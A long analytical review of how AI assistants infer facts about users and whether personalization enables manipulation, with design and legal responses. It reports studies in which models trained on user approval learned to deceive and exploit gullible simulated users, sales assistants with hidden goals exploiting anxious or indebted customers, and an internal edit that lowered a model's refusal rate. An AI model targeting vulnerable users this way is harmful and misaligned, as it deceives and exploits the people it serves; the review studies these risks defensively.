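Even a perfect privacy guarantee for the training data would leave the conversation unprotected. The guidelines by Kifer and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which Facebook "Likes" correlate with people's politics, religion and sexual orientation. A company could use differential privacy to learn those correlations without revealing anything about the people in its data, then infer the same traits for anybody whose Likes are public.

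A user's messages can serve the same purpose as public Likes. In the earlier example of pooling, a reward model learned to score flattery higher whenever a prompt showed that the user was alone. With enough such users, it could learn this from protected data too. A new user who gives the same cue contributed nothing to the training data, so making ε smaller would not protect them. Differential privacy limits what training reveals about the people in the dataset, but not what the trained model infers from a user's own messages.

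## How a model trained on everyone can single out one person

A model can learn to draw and exploit such inferences from users' approval alone. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in the experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where models learned to exploit 2% of simulated users.

### Learning to target 2% of users

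The targeting appeared in simulated therapy conversations. A language model played users who each described a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, wrote one reply to each user, and the model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. For training, Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

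Most of the simulated users did not reward bad advice, but 2% gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to carry on. A short note in the input described each user, much as a stored memory would. The notes implied that the 2% were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. The model learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned the most approval. In one conversation from these experiments, a trained model told an invented pharmacist that taking medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets was borrowing, not stealing.

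Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language missed the change. Mixing ordinary safety data into training improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

The note made exploitable users easy to recognize, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half of the users exploitable.

| What distinguished exploitable users | Result |
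|---|---|
| Clear differences in the first message, with no note | The model learned to target them faster than with the original note |
| Subtle differences in the first message, with no note | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing in the first message, and no note | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of the others |
| A note showing that they liked red, where other users liked blue | It learned faster than with the original note |

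The colour result suggests that deleting sensitive facts may not protect users, because a model can single out exploitable people using any characteristic that correlates with exploitability, even one that isn't sensitive, such as a liking for red.

When the first messages were identical, the model could tell users apart only by how they replied. Its mistakes would matter more if exploitable users were rare. If only 2% of users were exploitable and the model made mistakes at the same rate, only about 1 in 14 of its harmful conversations would be with an exploitable user, and the other 13 would tend to get bad ratings. Training would then presumably make the model more cautious, so targeting a rare weakness requires a clearer cue.

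All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who reward bad advice is enough to create the danger. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from exploitable feedback, but these are small by current standards. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to add much, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could learn from months of contact with one person.

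### Raters the model knows nothing about

Williams and colleagues contrast users with paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. It can learn only tactics that work on average across the annotators.

This contrast supports the case for population-level models and shows what makes a model population-level. Training links a cue to a preference when the people who write the cue also do the rating. In the earlier example of 100 users, the two who mentioned being alone were also the two who preferred flattery. If strangers had rated the same replies, the cue would not have predicted the ratings, unless the strangers imagined what a lonely person would like to hear. But annotators are not always strangers. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset talked to the model themselves,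 and Williams and colleagues point out that such conversations can reveal things about the rater.

Having strangers rate a model's responses would stop training from rewarding targeted manipulation, but a company can also instruct a model to do it. In Jiang and colleagues' study of customer assistants with hidden sales goals, the models had no special training and no profile of the customer, who disclosed one fact in one sentence. Disclosing money trouble increased exploitation, and so did disclosing anxiety. Among the nine open-source models, saying "I feel very anxious about this" raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points compared with saying the opposite. When the hidden instruction offered points for success and asked the model to consider what the customer wanted and feared, the effect of anxiety rose to 11.6 points and that of money trouble to 15.8.

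The models also adapted their tactics. They most often offered anxious customers relief, told customers short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment, and offered to be someone isolated customers could rely on. However, isolated customers were no more likely to be exploited than others, and customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were slightly safer than those who claimed to know a lot. One closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, exploited customers with money trouble less often than those without it, so targeting is not inevitable. The study used invented scenarios and single replies, and did not measure whether real customers would have given in.

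### What ordinary text gives away

Most people's messages reveal a lot about them, even if no single sentence states their weaknesses. Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated them along with their age, gender and country, in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. Of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, 34.5% contained personal information.

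The researchers removed every message their filter flagged as an explicit statement about the user's identity, such as "As a single mother". They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to guess each user's details from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of each group's members that the model correctly identified, and equals 1 when every guess is correct. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Country was probably the easiest because a history written in Portuguese, for example, points to Brazil. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

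The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who discussed technical subjects were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. As a result, it identified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country and did not recognize any of the users aged 45 or over as being that old. A manipulator who used these guesses would have a group-level model that put many people in the wrong group. This would accidentally protect some users a little, but they would also get pitches meant for someone else.

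The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that such inferences help a deceptive system, because it has to know what its listener will find believable. Models can sometimes also identify a particular person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses publicly available models to link pseudonymous accounts to real identities, and reports that it outperforms older techniques.

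A model may also know about a user from its training data. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, studied Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's email address in the model's input. They compared each of 280 identities with ordinary members of the public. The average differences were small, but the models treated some individuals noticeably differently. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often than usual. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often. The newest GPT and Claude models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, even when it changed their behaviour.

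None of this was manipulation, and the largest effects involved people with a public record. But differential privacy would probably not cover this case, because a well-known person appears in so many documents that hiding any one document would make little difference.

### Reading a model's picture of its user

A developer who wants to stop a model from using such inferences could look for them inside it. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report that several openly available chatbots contain a "User Model", a set of directions in their internal activity that correspond to guesses about the user. Researchers usually find these directions with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the user's age, from a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes as it reads.

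A probe can be highly accurate without showing that the model has inferred anything about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes trained in 2024 on Llama-2-Chat-13B, which read users' age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model, did about as well, and for age both reached 98%. The probes therefore showed that a user's age could be predicted from the conversations, but not that the chatbot had inferred it, though it may have.

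Stronger evidence comes from changing the representation and observing the effect, as Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They had three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, read conversations and then answer multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, politics and intent. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and fed these into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

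Editing the 128 numbers switched Llama 3.1's answer about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. When Holmov and colleagues edited the numbers to shift the model's representation of the user's intent from hostile towards harmless, its refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

About a fifth of this representation varied from user to user. The rest described a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-meaning, although the models were confident only that the user meant well. This resembles a population-level model with a small personal adjustment. The adjustment reflects the model's inferences about the user, which may be wrong, and the researchers chose in advance which inferences to ask about.

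### How well models predict individuals

Predicting what someone will do is different from knowing their age or politics. The best test of this ability to predict is a *digital twin*, a language model that is given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, with the twins' predictions.

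| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The measure is generous, since random answers score 0.629. Giving the twin hundreds of the person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, and the improvement over giving it demographic facts was not statistically significant.

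The correlation is more relevant to manipulation because it measures whether the twins can distinguish between people. Personal detail helps with this, but only a little. If answers follow a bell curve, a twin with a correlation of 0.2 would correctly predict which of two people will score higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that the study calculated this across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. A population-level model could score highly on that measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with.

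Newer models have not done much better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on 17 tasks from the survey that Peng and colleagues used to build their twins. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.3, and about half were no higher than chance might produce. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites another benchmark, Psych-201, on which giving an ordinary chatbot a description of a person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

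The type of information matters more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma used digital twins to predict answers to a personality questionnaire, a selection of closely related facts worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, and demographic facts alone did worse. A model may also invent missing information. In an example from *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a user mentioned rock climbing and a cat, and the model concluded that the user wanted to meet someone who shared a passion for adventure.

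Twins can also fail to reproduce weaknesses that many people share. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Across five of the models, twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A manipulator who rehearsed on such twins would misjudge which tricks work on people. This may be changing, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known biases, while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

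These results suggest that today's models cannot simulate a person in detail, but targeting someone does not require that. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and a seller can predict exploitability with a correlation of 0.2. If both the predictions and people's susceptibility follow bell curves, between 5% and 6% of the users the seller ranks in the top 2% will be exploitable. That is nearly three times the normal rate, although most of the list is still wrong. An assistant can also correct its guesses during a conversation, whereas the twins used only old survey answers.

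### Four ways to keep a deployed system coarse

Developers can restrict what an assistant stores, what it receives, what it computes or what it outputs.

| Measure | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or user profile | Facts from earlier conversations | Everything in the current conversation |
| Stripping the input | Names, account details and stated characteristics | The subject of the request, and cues nobody thought to remove |
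| Erasing attributes inside the model | The influence of attributes on the developer's list | Attributes that are not on the list |
| The same answer for the same task | Differences in treatment within a task | Differences between tasks, and in how people reply |

Switching off memory would prevent an assistant from using earlier conversations to build up a picture of somebody over months. It would also leave the assistant with less information, because even the first 5% of a long ChatGPT history can be dozens of messages, more than many single conversations contain. But one sentence was enough for the customer assistants to exploit, and two messages were enough for the therapy model to recognize subtle differences. The developer also has to withhold account details from the model, such as the email address in Claude Code.

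Removing personal information from the input is difficult. After Zaman and Garimella removed explicit statements about identity, the remaining text still revealed the user's gender more than half the time. A filter that looked for sensitive facts would also miss personal details that aren't sensitive, such as a favourite colour.

A message can reveal a private fact without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that write messages on a user's behalf. The assistants had access to memories that implied something private, such as diabetes, and were given routine tasks that did not require mentioning it, such as booking a hotel. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases, but they might still ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Another model, which saw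 only the request and the reply, included the right condition among its three best guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, after the rate for users without the condition was subtracted. A case counted if any of five sampled replies gave the condition away. A shop's assistant that stores nothing about its customers could therefore still learn about them from their own assistants.

A stricter version would place a separate system in front of the assistant to rewrite each message as a bare request. "Money is extremely tight, should I take the refund or the voucher?" would become "Compare the refund and the voucher." This would remove tone, mood and most incidental detail. But the rewriting system would still receive the full messages, so somebody would have to make sure that it only rewrote them.

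Erasing attributes inside the model leaves the message unchanged but is meant to stop part of it from having any effect. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, then asked five models to recommend films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed all five models' recommendations, while hints that the user was white did not significantly change any model's. In the three smallest models, they measured the difference in internal activity between the paired conversations and removed it as the model answered.

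This often reduced the influence of the hints and left the models' general abilities largely intact. It worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But whether Yan and colleagues could remove one attribute without disturbing another depended on the model and the attribute. Similarly, Holmov and colleagues found that changing one belief about the user also changed answers about other attributes in 37% of cases.

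The developer must also find the right signal to erase. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on users who stated facts about themselves. The probes scored about 0.98 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A developer might therefore erase the signal produced when users say they are lonely, but miss what the model infers from a message sent at one in the morning. Developers can also erase only the signals they think to look for, while ordinary training can use any cue that predicts approval.

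The most direct approach is to restrict the output. A developer could require that, for the same task, the assistant's possible replies be almost equally likely whoever is asking. The condition resembles differential privacy:

chance of a reply to user A ≤ e^ε × chance of the same reply to user B

At ε = 0, everyone with the same task gets the same replies with the same probabilities, as they should from a population-level assistant. A slightly looser limit can allow a large difference over a conversation. At ε = 0.1 per reply, a particular series of 50 replies could be 148 times as likely for one user as for another.

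Auditors could test whether a system follows this rule without access to its internals. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an outsider can often work out what a personalized agent has stored about its user from its choices, especially by asking follow-up questions. If the outsider can recover facts about the user from the agent's answers, those answers must depend on those facts. Defences that reduced this leakage could also remove useful personalization, as one would expect from the rule.

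The rule depends on which requests count as the same task. If "help me stop gambling" and "help me choose a pension" are different tasks, the rule lets the assistant treat the people who make those requests differently, and only some people make the first. If all requests count as the same task, the assistant has to give everybody the same reply whatever they ask.

Even a fixed script can sort people by their reactions. Suppose an assistant asks every customer the same first question, then uses the same rules for everyone to choose the next question based on the answer. Ten yes-or-no answers can separate customers into 1,024 types, and 33 would in principle be enough to give everyone on Earth a different sequence. It would take more in practice because real answers overlap and contain mistakes. But the therapy model that started with identical messages could learn about users only from their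 replies, and it still treated exploitable users harmfully almost four times as often as the rest. To prevent this completely, an assistant would have to answer every message as though it were the first, which would leave it unable to follow a conversation.

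## What is given up, and designs in between

An assistant that treats every message as its first is an extreme case, but users also lose something under milder limits on individual detail. Premise 4 is that this loss is acceptable. Whether it is depends on who bears it and whether a design between the extremes could avoid most of it.

### People with unusual preferences

A pooled model predicts a person's choices less accurately when fewer others share their tastes. Suppose the majority of users choose a direct answer over a cautious one 80% of the time, and the minority do so 20% of the time. If the majority makes up 60% of users, the pooled rate is 56%, which is wrong by 24 percentage points for the majority and 36 for the minority. If the majority makes up 90%, the pooled rate is 74%, and the errors are 6 points and 54. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*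 (2024) shows that the minority always has the larger error, and that this error grows with the majority's share.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured this loss on several datasets. One had eight simulated users, whose choices came from existing reward models. The majority's choice matched one user 93% of the time and another only 33%, which is worse than a coin toss. Training a separate reward model for each user corrected the problem, but a method that also learned from other users' choices corrected it only partly.

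The loss was much smaller among real people. Among five people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each person's own 81% to 87% of the time, and most personalized methods did about as well as the pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues also found no detectable benefit from modelling how users differ from the typical user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls the empirical case for personalized training "mixed". But data from five prolific raters of summaries can't tell us much about people with rare needs, and an average can hide a large loss, or serious manipulation, that affects only a few people.

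Personalization can make a model worse in other ways. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that scored well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Those scores fell by up to 20% with the artificial datasets but hardly changed with the Reddit summaries. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) adds that personalization can harm people whose choices don't reliably reflect what they want, and that such people may do better with a less personalized tool. The smart pantry owner who eats Doritos because they are there might be one of them.

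### Teaching and medical advice

Gârbacea argues that personalization matters most where the consequences are serious. Health information has to suit a patient's literacy and culture, for example, and teaching has to suit the pupil. Gârbacea asserts these benefits without measuring them. The paper's main figure is a 15% to 30% advantage for personalized models over others on LaMP, a benchmark of how well a model reproduces a particular user's writing and choices. A higher score shows that the model imitates the user more closely, but not that a patient understood the advice or a pupil learned anything. The Penn–Geisinger flu trial is better evidence of a benefit because it measured whether people got vaccinated.

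A population-level assistant can still use what patients tell it about themselves. "Which painkiller can I take with warfarin?" and "Which painkiller is best?" are different tasks, so it can answer both well while giving everyone who asks the same question the same answer. Patients lose out if they take warfarin, a blood thinner, but don't mention it because they don't know it matters. An assistant with a stored list of their medicines could warn them against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. One without a list would have to ask everybody what else they take, as a pharmacist might. That is a small burden here, but it grows with the number of facts that might matter, and a tutor that started from nothing in every lesson would waste much of a pupil's time.

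### Recognizing people who need protection

Information that helps a manipulator can also help an assistant protect someone. If an assistant knows that a customer buys things when lonely late at night, it can save an offer for those hours or stop making offers then. Without that knowledge, it can do neither. Knowing that a user is twelve years old, is thinking about suicide, or believes whatever the assistant tells them can likewise help an assistant exploit or protect that user.

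Some of this protection would survive in a population-level assistant. A message that mentions suicide contains the warning sign itself, so the assistant can give the same careful reply to anyone who sends it. But it would miss signs spread over several conversations. Suppose a teenager says on Monday that life isn't worth living, and on Thursday asks for help writing farewell letters to friends. An assistant with a record of Monday's conversation would have good reason to suspect a risk of suicide, but one that sees only Thursday's message might assume the teenager is moving away.

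New York has legislated on both sides of this dilemma. Since November 2025, it has required operators of AI companions to have protocols for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars chatbots from using what they learned in earlier sessions about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Applied strictly, the second law would stop a chatbot from using a minor's earlier disclosures to detect the danger signs covered by the first. California made a similar compromise in September 2026. Its new law switches off persistent memory for children by default but also requires a crisis protocol, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

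One way to avoid identifying vulnerable people is to protect everybody. California lets operators of companion chatbots choose between checking users' ages and giving all users the protections meant for children. Similarly, the safety rules in the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act apply unless the company has established that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The drawback of this population-level solution is that adults face restrictions meant for children, which in California include a default limit of two hours a day.

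Protecting people who are easily led is harder, because no document proves that someone is gullible. A company that wanted to treat them more carefully would first have to list its most exploitable customers. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some harmful personalized pricing when a trader knows with "reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable, but it would not require traders to process extra personal data to find out, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This protects customers' privacy, but it also lets a company escape the ban by not checking whether its customers are vulnerable.

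### Gârbacea's bounded personalization

A model may use someone's vulnerabilities to persuade them. Gârbacea also describes a slower danger, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards what is profitable and then appears to be serving their wishes.

Gârbacea responds that pooling also manipulates people, by making them more alike. She cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She concludes that the risks of personalization are manageable, but the downsides of refusing it are "certain and ongoing".

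This answer is only partly convincing. Making people's opinions more alike may well be harmful, but an assistant that gives everyone the same bland response is not necessarily bypassing their judgement. The drawbacks of refusing personalization are also less certain than Gârbacea suggests, because in some of the studies personalization did little to improve predictions for real people.

The more useful part of the proposal is *bounded personalization*, which lets a system adapt some things to the user but not others. Tone, length, format and level of expertise may vary freely. Sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable users call for safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone. The table applies these bounds to harms from earlier experiments and to the example of the lonely customer.

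| Harm | How the bounds treat it | Would they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an exploitable user that stealing medicine is only borrowing | Safety must be the same for everyone | Yes, if the developer can enforce the rule |
| Steering a customer who is short of money from a refund to a smaller voucher | Vulnerable users need safeguards | Only if the safeguards reveal the hidden sales goal |
| Taking a user's side in a quarrel because of a stored profile | Tone may vary, but value-laden topics need safeguards | Partly |
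| Holding back a genuine offer until a customer is lonely | The bounds do not mention timing | Probably not |

The bounds also leave it unclear whether harm to the user is covered. Gârbacea mainly distinguishes behaviour that affects other people, which must be universal, from behaviour that mostly affects the user, which may vary. The list of things that must stay universal includes content that harms third parties, but content that harms users appears only in the accompanying text. Most manipulation harms the person being manipulated, so bounds based on the list alone would not cover most of it.

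Another difficulty is that Gârbacea treats emphasis as a matter of style, when persuaders won Moore and colleagues' game by choosing which facts to reveal. A sales assistant could tell one customer about a loan's low monthly payment and another about its quick approval. Both statements might be true, but neither customer would hear about the total cost. A rule that only required accuracy would allow this. A stricter rule could require the assistant to give everyone the same important facts, but somebody would have to decide which facts were important for every product and question.

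Gârbacea proposes several ways to enforce the bounds, including preference models that people can inspect, independent audits, and teams that try to make a system adapt in harmful ways. These would help most with harms that are recognizable in a single reply, and less when each reply is acceptable by itself and the harm comes from matching the reply to a particular person.

### Broad groups, style and user-held profiles

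A developer could instead limit how much information a system has about each user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training a separate reward model for each segment of the population. This serves minorities better than one pooled model, and it lets an assistant treat children differently from adults without any information about users beyond their age group.

Group-level models can still expose a vulnerable group, because a tactic that works badly on the population may work very well on some of its members. Suppose a tenth of a company's customers are over 75, and the company has two misleading pitches for an investment. Pitch A fools 6% of younger customers and 4% of those over 75. Pitch B fools 1% of younger customers and 20% of those over 75. With a population-level model, the company would send everyone pitch A, which fools 5.8% of customers overall, compared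 with 2.9% for pitch B. With a model that includes age bands, it would send pitch B to everyone over 75, and five times as many of them would lose money. The company would need to know only each customer's age band, and differential privacy would not prevent this targeting.

A group also stops being broad when a developer defines it by several characteristics at once. Date of birth, sex and postal area were enough to pick out Governor Weld's medical records. A rule that allowed group-level models would therefore have to limit how many characteristics a system could combine, and probably set a minimum size for each group.

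Another design personalizes style but keeps the arguments, offers and recommendations the same for everyone. Argyle and colleagues tested something close to this and found no clear advantage over generic messages, which suggests developers could allow personal styles at little risk. But Simchon and colleagues' results on wording matched to personality are a reason for some caution. Warmth is also hard to separate from sycophancy, so length, reading level and language are safer to vary than praise and sympathy.

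*Profiles that users hold and edit* would give people control over what an assistant knows about them. A user might list a preference for short answers, metric units and vegetarian recipes without mentioning a recent divorce. Such a profile need not take long to create. Dong and colleagues tested one method with artificial users and found that it needed only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to perform nearly as well as a model trained on far more.

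Keeping a profile on the user's own device prevents a company from copying it, but an assistant can still exploit what it reads there. People may also leave the settings alone, or find that they make little difference. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission told TikTok that its "not interested" button might not be enough to change what users see. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on what users say they prefer and stop using the time they spend watching a video. A system that followed this advice would still be personalized, but it would learn less from moments when people act against their own wishes.

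Another design would use individual data only for protection. A separate system could look for signs that a user is a child or in crisis, and send the assistant only an instruction to switch to a fixed set of safer replies. New York's new chatbot law applies a similar principle to age checks by requiring companies to delete the age information afterwards, according to Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors*.

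This design can tolerate many false alarms if the safer replies do little harm to people who don't need them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users is in crisis, and that the system recognizes 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 900 people in crisis and 9,990 who were not. Showing all of them a helpline number would be a small nuisance, but locking them out of their accounts would be much worse.

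However, the flag itself is dangerous. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to use a note about users' favourite colour to target the exploitable ones, and a flag that marked people as vulnerable would be a much better cue. The developer would have to keep the flag away from any system that recommends products, and out of any training that rewards the model for winning users' approval. Another program could also infer that a user had been flagged by reading the model's replies and detecting the switch to safer ones. This is the only intermediate design that directly addresses the dilemma, but it depends on the company keeping valuable information from its own sales department.

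### Laws that limit personalization

Lawmakers have already put limits on personalization, though none requires population-level models in general. The table lists the main examples and proposals.

| Rule | What it limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms must offer recommendations without profiling | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Some harmful exploitation of vulnerable people and groups | Has applied since February 2025 |
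| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalized feeds for minors without parental consent | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| New York's new chatbot law | Use of minors' personal details from earlier sessions | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law | Persistent chatbot memory for children | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Profiling-based feeds and chatbots' use of memory with minors | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
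| EU Digital Fairness Act | Some personalized advertising and pricing | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, comes closest to a right to a coarse system. For every recommender system they use, very large platforms and search engines must let users choose a version that works without profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour. A feed without profiling is not necessarily population-level, because it might show the latest posts from accounts the user follows, which still reflects that user's tastes.

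A right to choose such a feed does little for users if the platform makes it hard to use. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes how the Dutch organization Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choices and make the alternative easy to find. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, then lost an appeal in March and took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. By the end of July, the European Commission had not published detailed guidance on how these controls should work. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has made a similar complaint about YouTube.

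The Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament want platforms to show non-personalized recommendations by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. This would protect people who never look at their settings, but anyone could still turn personalization back on, including the people it harms most.

Article 5 of the AI Act limits what a system does rather than what it knows. It bans AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026) explains that the ban applies only under conditions concerning distorted behaviour and harm. A chatbot that pushed ruinous loans on people in debt might well break this rule. The assistant with the lonely customer probably would not, because loneliness is not clearly one of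 the protected vulnerabilities and an unwanted lamp is not a significant harm. The Digital Fairness Act could have filled part of this gap. The Commission's preferred option included a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal's article on advertising omits it.

The proposed Act is tougher on shared weaknesses. It would ban any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not it is personalized. The Brussels Times reports that companies would no longer be allowed to mislead people about a product's availability or popularity, so the false notice that stock is running out would be illegal even if every customer saw it.

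New York's SAFE for Kids Act restricts personalization for minors. Social media platforms with "addictive" feeds will need a parent's verifiable consent before showing one to a minor or sending a minor night-time notifications, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. To identify minors, platforms will have to verify the age of users who claim to be over 17, using methods such as government identification, images or cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation* (2026). The law is meant to reduce what platforms do with personal data, but it also requires them to check adults' ages.

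### What happens when a feed is no longer personalized

A large experiment in India shows what users and companies might lose. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes the experiment, run with a social media platform similar to TikTok that had about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalized feed with randomly selected posts for two million users chosen at random. Another six million kept the usual feed.

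Over a month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, which here meant abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority. The number of toxic posts seen fell from 38 to about 19 among users who had previously seen the most, but rose from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the fewest. Personalization had been catering to some people's interest in such posts while shielding others from them.

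People also partly offset the change. They were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, so the number they shared fell by only 20%. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, those whose use had fallen most reported spending more time on other platforms, and Kalra found no detectable change in political attitudes. If only one company gives up personalization, some of the people most affected may move to other platforms.

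The 35% drop is probably larger than a good population-level feed would cause, because random posts are a poor substitute for posts that people in general like. Time spent on a platform also doesn't measure how much people benefit from it. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalization for four weeks. Afterwards, these users spent less time on Douyin than a control group and said they worked or studied more efficiently. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users switched to a less personalized feed for a week. They used the app less and felt more in control of their use, but enjoyed it less.
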